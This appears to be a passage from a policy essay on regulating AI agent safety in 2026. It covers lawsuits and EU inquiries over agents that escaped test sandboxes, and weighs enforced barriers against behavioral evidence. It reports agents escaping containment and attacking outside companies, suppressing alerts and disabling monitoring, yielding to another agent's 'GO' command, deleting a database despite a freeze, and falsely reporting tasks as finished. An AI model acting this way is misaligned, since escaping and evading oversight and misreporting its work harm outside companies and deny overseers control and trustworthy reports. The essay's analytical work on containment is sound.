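| 10,000 runs in which no agent went online | Probably not, since the agents may never have tried |
| A partner's assurance that the network is closed | Probably not, if nobody checked |
| Refused connections from every type of test machine, repeated after each change | Probably, for a claim that agents have no direct internet access |
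| The same, plus a failed escape attempt by the strongest model in use | Probably, for a claim limited to models no more capable than that one |

Even the last row doesn't fully support the word "sealed," so a narrower claim is safest. A claim can also lose its basis. After OpenAI's staff saw disallowed internet access in late May, its earlier sandbox tests could no longer justify telling customers without qualification that the environment was isolated.

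The doctrine applies only to claims that could affect customers' decisions, which leaves a large gap. The false statement in Anthropic's test prompts, that Claude had no internet access, was addressed to the model, not to customers. A developer that tells the public nothing about its sandboxes also has no claim to substantiate, even if the sandboxes are poor.

The FTC has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a demand is a step in an investigation, not an accusation, and is not evidence of whether either company's safeguards were adequate.

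The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it separate enforced limits from instructions to the model? | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly not, though the system must be able to log events and people must be able to stop it | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | Part of the amended AI Act | No | Safeguards that demonstrably work |
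| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the duties behind it | Partly, since sandboxes appear among its security measures | Adversarial tests and a written justification |
| SB 53 | In force | No | A published framework that the developer follows |
| FTC substantiation doctrine | In force | Only if the company's claim does | A reasonable basis before the claim |

### California's case against OpenAI

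On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses them of violating its Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

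| What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | It acknowledges this |
| OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped | Staff saw signs, but leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate their significance |
| OpenAI lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times and publicly disclosed only 27 cases | The complaint attributes the larger number to OpenAI's own answers to investigators |
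| OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices | It has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office |

The deception claim depends on whether what OpenAI told people was true, while the nuisance claim depends more on what OpenAI did. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" its public models' protections during experiments. Testers often have a good reason to do this, but safety then depends more on the barrier around the test, which the state alleges OpenAI knew was flawed.

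The state uses evidence about model behavior against OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A company that knows its models often attempt forbidden actions has less excuse for a weak boundary. Unfortunately, this may make developers more reluctant to measure how often their models attempt such actions, or to publish the results.

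OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It has a point that the problem is widespread, since Google also disclosed in September, as Soares notes, that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. But that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could require a specific barrier and proof that it works.

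### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step and says they went to more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital, summarizing a Euractiv report, adds that the Commission wanted evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

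OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office reportedly found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, one of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This question is about an enforced constraint, but a developer that simply answers yes gives the Commission only its own word, which auditors call inquiry.

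On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any finding against either company.

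### Is testing exempt?

The companies may have a defense even if their sandboxes are poor. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the Act does not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test, regardless of what the model does afterwards.

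*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the inquiries as raising this question. The exemption argument has at least four replies, some stronger than others.

The Commission told Soares in September that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. An exemption for everything before release can't entirely cancel a duty that begins during training, at least for models that later reach the market. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg similarly said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

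Another reply is that the exemption covers activity before release, so it would not protect a test on a model already on sale. Anthropic's incidents involved four different models, so whether the exemption applies may differ between incidents.

The Act also says that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. It defines such testing as something a provider does deliberately, to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, though regulators could argue that a test became a real-world test once its agents reached real companies. That argument is attractive because it would make the exemption depend on whether the boundary held.

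The Commission may already have acted as though the Act covers tests. According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a software package registry. A duty to report that incident makes little sense if the Act doesn't cover it, but no court has tested this reading of the Act.

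A separate exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It would be hard to apply to a commercial model, though a company might try to claim it for a model it never releases.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have reached no clear consensus. He describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. The EU's Product Liability Directive raises a related problem, because a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

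## Arguments over which should count for more

If regulators do examine what a company did to prevent an incident, they will have to decide how much credit to give a barrier and how much to give a well-trained model. The case for favoring barriers has three premises:

1. A safety claim should hold even if the model misbehaves.
2. Only limits outside the model hold in that situation.
3. People can inspect those limits.

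If all three are true, an assessor should give enforced constraints more weight than behavioral assurance. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* argues this at the greatest length. Its "runtime contract" is a set of rules that the software around the model enforces while the agent works. Some of the rules block dangerous actions, using sandboxes, permission checks and monitors. The rest stop the system from accepting a task as finished until the record contains evidence a program can check without trusting the model, such as a passing rerun of the developers' own tests.

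### Testing the premises

After the summer of 2026, it is easy to accept that a claim should hold even if the model misbehaves. But barriers fail too, so anyone who wants a claim to hold when any one safeguard fails will ask for evidence of both barriers and instructions, without preferring either. An assessor who prefers barriers needs a further reason, such as that they fail less often or that their failures are easier to notice.

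The runtime-contract paper argues that a permission check applies an exact rule, so a breach is visible and engineers can repair the rule within hours. Training, it says, rewards a model according to a learned approximation of what people want, and the model can silently exploit the difference between that approximation and what they actually want. This contrast is fair for a simple permission check, but OpenAI's agents were at times getting past their barrier for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

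The premise that only external limits survive attack is nearly right. The exception is a model too weak to do the harm. External limits also hold only against attackers up to some level of skill.

Limits are harder for people to inspect when they change often. The database company can list every right its agent's account holds. A research lab has a much harder job, as Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of researchers building and changing the environments in which models train. Any change can undo an assumption someone made when securing the environment.

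### What the surveys support

The runtime-contract paper backs its argument with a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents dating from March 2016 (Microsoft's chatbot Tay) to January 2026. The researchers judged that working safeguards around the model would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals.

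Asking the question this way favors barriers because it assumes the barrier never fails and leaves out whether a better-behaved model would also have prevented the incident. Often it would have. For example, Replit's agent would not have deleted the database if it had obeyed the freeze.

The safeguards in the survey include output filters and monitors, which are often AI models themselves. The paper concedes that such classifiers are fragile in some of the same ways as training, so an enforced constraint might not have stopped all 40 of the "preventable" incidents. The survey also ends before the summer of 2026, when several barriers that organizations trusted turned out to be absent or broken.

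The survey is more persuasive on cases like a disputed 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business. Press reports blamed a coding agent, Kiro, that engineers had allowed to delete and rebuild part of a system, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Under either explanation, a narrower permission would probably have prevented the disruption. The paper treats the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident, and the survey can support little more than that.

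A second audit covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly claimed to have finished a task or given a correct answer. In 13 of them, the model made something up, as when ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer six court decisions that did not exist. A program that looked up each citation would have caught that. The researchers also examined 12 agent systems and found only two documented as running such a check before accepting work as finished. One of those two is a benchmark rather than a product.

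This is good evidence that an agent's own report proves little. It is weaker evidence about prevention, because a final check would catch a false report about a deletion only after the data was gone. The paper accepts that destructive actions need an earlier barrier. The check can also be too lenient. In research the paper cites, 7.8% of apparently correct code fixes on a benchmark failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests.

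The last count covers the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025. Among those on alignment, about 58–64% concern training and 5–8% concern safeguards in use, a ratio of roughly 8–12 to one. The count shows what researchers at those conferences work on but doesn't measure which approach works better. The paper notes that much work on safeguards appears elsewhere. Training may also get more attention because it is the harder problem. At most, the imbalance suggests that more research on safeguards would be worthwhile.

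None of these counts compares a barrier with a measured attempt rate on the same cases, so they can't show which deserves more credit. The argument for barriers therefore depends mainly on its premises.

### Harm within the permissions

A boundary relies on features of an action that software can check, such as the file, account or address involved, or the number of records. Many harmful actions share all these features with good ones. An assistant that gives a customer dangerous medical advice sends text to that customer, just as it does when the advice is sound. A coding agent with permission to edit a file can introduce a fault into it.

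Some harms that seem impossible to block only need a more specific rule. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. A rule limiting it to the reservations of the customer who made the request would fix this. Bhushan (2026) sees a similar weakness in AISI's tests in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, since the agents could do more than their operators meant to authorize.

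Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warns that an agent could gradually collect data, credentials and influence without any single step breaking a rule. A cap on the number of records an agent may read in a day would limit some of this, but whoever sets the cap has to know in advance what to count.

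Supporters of the runtime contract reply that it needs to control only the agent's effects, not its thoughts. A message starts to matter when the agent sends it, and software can then check the recipient, the attachments and whether anyone approved it. Where a task has no checkable standard, they would have a person approve any action that changes something outside the system.

That reply works for an email sent to the wrong person, but much less well for bad advice, which goes to the right person through the right channel. Human approval is also a weak safeguard when requests are frequent, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers showed.

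### Wide access and stronger models

Access makes agents useful, so developers tend to grant more of it as models improve. Anthropic divides the risk of its agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the wider access it now gives Claude makes its developers more productive. Evidence that a model behaves well can therefore lead a company to relax its boundaries, which increases the damage the model could do if that evidence is wrong.

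More capable models are also better at finding flaws in boundaries. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills because the machine has too many features to attack, and even a display adds some.

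Defenders of barriers can answer that this is a reason to use smaller, hardened mechanisms rather than give up on isolation. The runtime-contract paper adds that a model capable of ignoring external limits could also deceive the people testing it, so greater capability weakens both kinds of evidence. But a small checking mechanism can have a proof like seL4's, and nobody has a comparable proof for a large model's behavior.

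Green tries to referee this dispute. He says security specialists think AI labs simply need better infrastructure, while alignment researchers think a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually find a way around any sandbox, so developers must make sure it doesn't want to cause harm.

Green sides with the security specialists on the incidents so far. He argues that OpenAI had effectively no security team with clear authority over its research runs, and that in August it was still writing rules about who could stop one. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Green concludes that the labs have not done containment properly, so nobody can tell whether the problem is the models or the infrastructure. On this view, the incidents are poor evidence that good containment fails.

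But Green doubts that better sandboxes would be enough. He compares a useful agent's sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass. The walls force the traffic through one place, but somebody still has to inspect it. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so other models have to inspect it, and those models will probably be cheaper and less capable than the agents they guard. He calls this "just another version of the alignment problem."

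Sealing the walls completely has another cost, because an agent with no connections can more easily tell that it is in a test.

Green may be a little too pessimistic about guards, because they have a narrower job than the agent and can block anything doubtful. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the filters that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the results are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. Green is still right that giving credit for such a guard means giving credit for how a model behaves.

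Green worries most about obedience. During OpenAI's incident, an agent that had judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" changed its mind after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green fears that a malicious message could spread similarly among personal assistants, each acting on it and passing it to the next. He discusses Muse, a personal agent from Meta that runs in a container, has no direct access to users' credentials and needs a separate program to approve its actions. He admires the design but still expects such a message to get through eventually.

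No agent in this scenario has to leave its sandbox. A strict rule against an assistant sending anything after reading an outside message would stop the spread, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering email.

### When a barrier fails unnoticed

Labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents. But Ritika Verma, who studies AI security policy at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that detection still lags behind and that containment depends on it.

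An earlier report that she co-wrote, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), sets out a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in live products. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, signs of deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale illustrates the difficulty, because an incident that nobody detects leaves the apparent level unchanged.

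Verma's argument is too strong if it means that a barrier can't work unseen. A database server refuses a forbidden command whether or not anyone is watching. The argument is much stronger as a point about evidence, because a company will keep claiming credit for a broken barrier until somebody notices. Supporters of barriers can fairly reply that detection alone doesn't stop anything, and that some damage may be irreversible by the time an alert arrives.

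Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers and writes that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Once the sandbox had failed and the network was open, the model's own conduct was the main protection for outside companies, and better conduct would have prevented the attacks.

Skeptics can answer that stating this aim is not evidence that Claude meets it. Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem, and the company calls building tests that reliably represent behavior in use an open research problem.

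Part of this disagreement comes from confusing what a developer should build with what an assessor should credit. A developer has good reason to train a model to behave well even if the barriers around it fail, but an assessor has to judge how good the evidence is that it would. Someone could consistently insist on that training and still give it little credit in an assessment.

### Three rules a regulator could adopt

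A regulator could turn these arguments into at least three different rules:

- Behavior earns no credit where an enforced limit is feasible.
- Both kinds of evidence earn credit, but behavior can reduce the estimated risk by no more than a fixed factor.
- The credit for behavior depends on how much harm a failure could do.

Two examples show how the rules differ. Suppose the regulator normally accepts a 0.1% chance of serious harm. In its safety case, the database company put the chance of a gap in the boundary at 1%, the chance of an attempted deletion during the quarter at no more than 9.5%, and the combined risk at 0.095%.

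The other example is a health insurer's chat assistant, where the harm is telling a customer with urgent symptoms to wait until morning. Doctors have tested it on 4,000 varied urgent cases without such a failure, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.075% per urgent conversation.

The database company fails under a rule that gives behavior no credit where a limit is feasible. Its boundary alone leaves a 1% risk, and to pass, the company would have to be 99.9% sure that the boundary holds. The health assistant's test results are enough for it to pass, because no boundary can separate good advice from bad.

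However, people can disagree about what is "feasible." The insurer could program the assistant to answer every mention of a symptom with a fixed message to call a doctor. That is an enforced limit, but it would remove most of the reason for having the assistant. The regulator would have to decide how much usefulness a developer must give up.

This rule gives developers a strong incentive to build barriers. It also gives them an incentive to make an agent's duties so broad or vague that no limit fits them, since they could then rely on behavior alone. The rule gives no credit for better conduct behind a barrier, so two companies with identical sandboxes would be credited equally even if one company's model tried to escape far more often.

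The regulator might cap the effect of behavioral evidence at a tenfold reduction in the estimated risk, as safety engineers usually do for an operator's response to an alarm. The database company would then have a risk of 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, and just pass. If it ran 60,000 clean trials instead of 6,000, the chance of an attempt would fall to about 1%, but the regulator would still count the risk as 0.1%. The company could lower that figure only by strengthening the boundary.

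A cap makes some sense because more trials can't correct for tests that don't resemble real use. But if the regulator starts by assuming that the health assistant always gives dangerous advice, a tenfold reduction leaves a 10% risk, and no amount of testing could get it approved. If the regulator starts from the measured failure rate, the cap has no effect. A workable version would have to lift the cap where no enforced limit exists, which reopens the argument over feasibility.

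The remaining rule starts with the harm. For example, the regulator could set three levels:

- If the company can quickly undo the harm, behavior alone may support the claim, and a 10% risk is acceptable.
- If a failure could seriously hurt one person or business, both kinds of evidence count in full toward the 0.1% limit.
- If a single failure could hurt many people, an enforced limit has to meet 0.1% by itself.

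With a tested backup, the database company could pass with its behavioral evidence alone, which puts the risk at 9.5%. Without a backup, it would need both kinds of evidence, and it would pass because together they put the risk at 0.095%. If the same database held the medication records of a large hospital network, the company would fail, because its boundary alone leaves a 1% risk, which is too high.

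The health assistant passes at the middle level if the regulator considers one conversation at a time. But even with a failure rate below 0.075%, an assistant that handles 10,000 urgent conversations a year could give dangerous advice to seven or eight people. If the regulator counted the year's harm together, it could put the assistant at the highest level, where it would fail because it has no enforced limit. The regulator has to decide how to count harm before it sees the test results.

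| Rule | Database agent | Health assistant | What developers gain from doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for behavior where a limit is feasible | Fails at 1% | Passes below 0.075%, if no limit is feasible | Building barriers, or arguing that none would work |
| Behavioral credit capped at tenfold | Just passes at 0.1% | Fails at 10%, unless the regulator lifts the cap | Testing up to the cap, then improving the barrier |
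| Credit according to harm | Passes with or without a backup, but fails if one deletion could hurt many people | Passes if the regulator judges one conversation at a time | Making failures less damaging, or describing them as less damaging |

The harm-based rule seems the best of the three. It requires barriers where a single failure could be disastrous, and it allows useful products whose risks no barrier can control. Its weakness is that developers gain from underrating the harm. Boeing's hazard rating for the 737 MAX was too low because the company assumed pilots would respond correctly. A regulator should therefore have developers rate the harm assuming the model behaves as badly as it can.

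For the database company, the cheapest way to pass under this rule is probably to keep a backup that the agent can't reach and regularly practice restoring it. Keeping the agent away from the backup requires its own enforced constraint. Unlike the limit on deletion, the backup would also help if the agent overwrote every customer's record.
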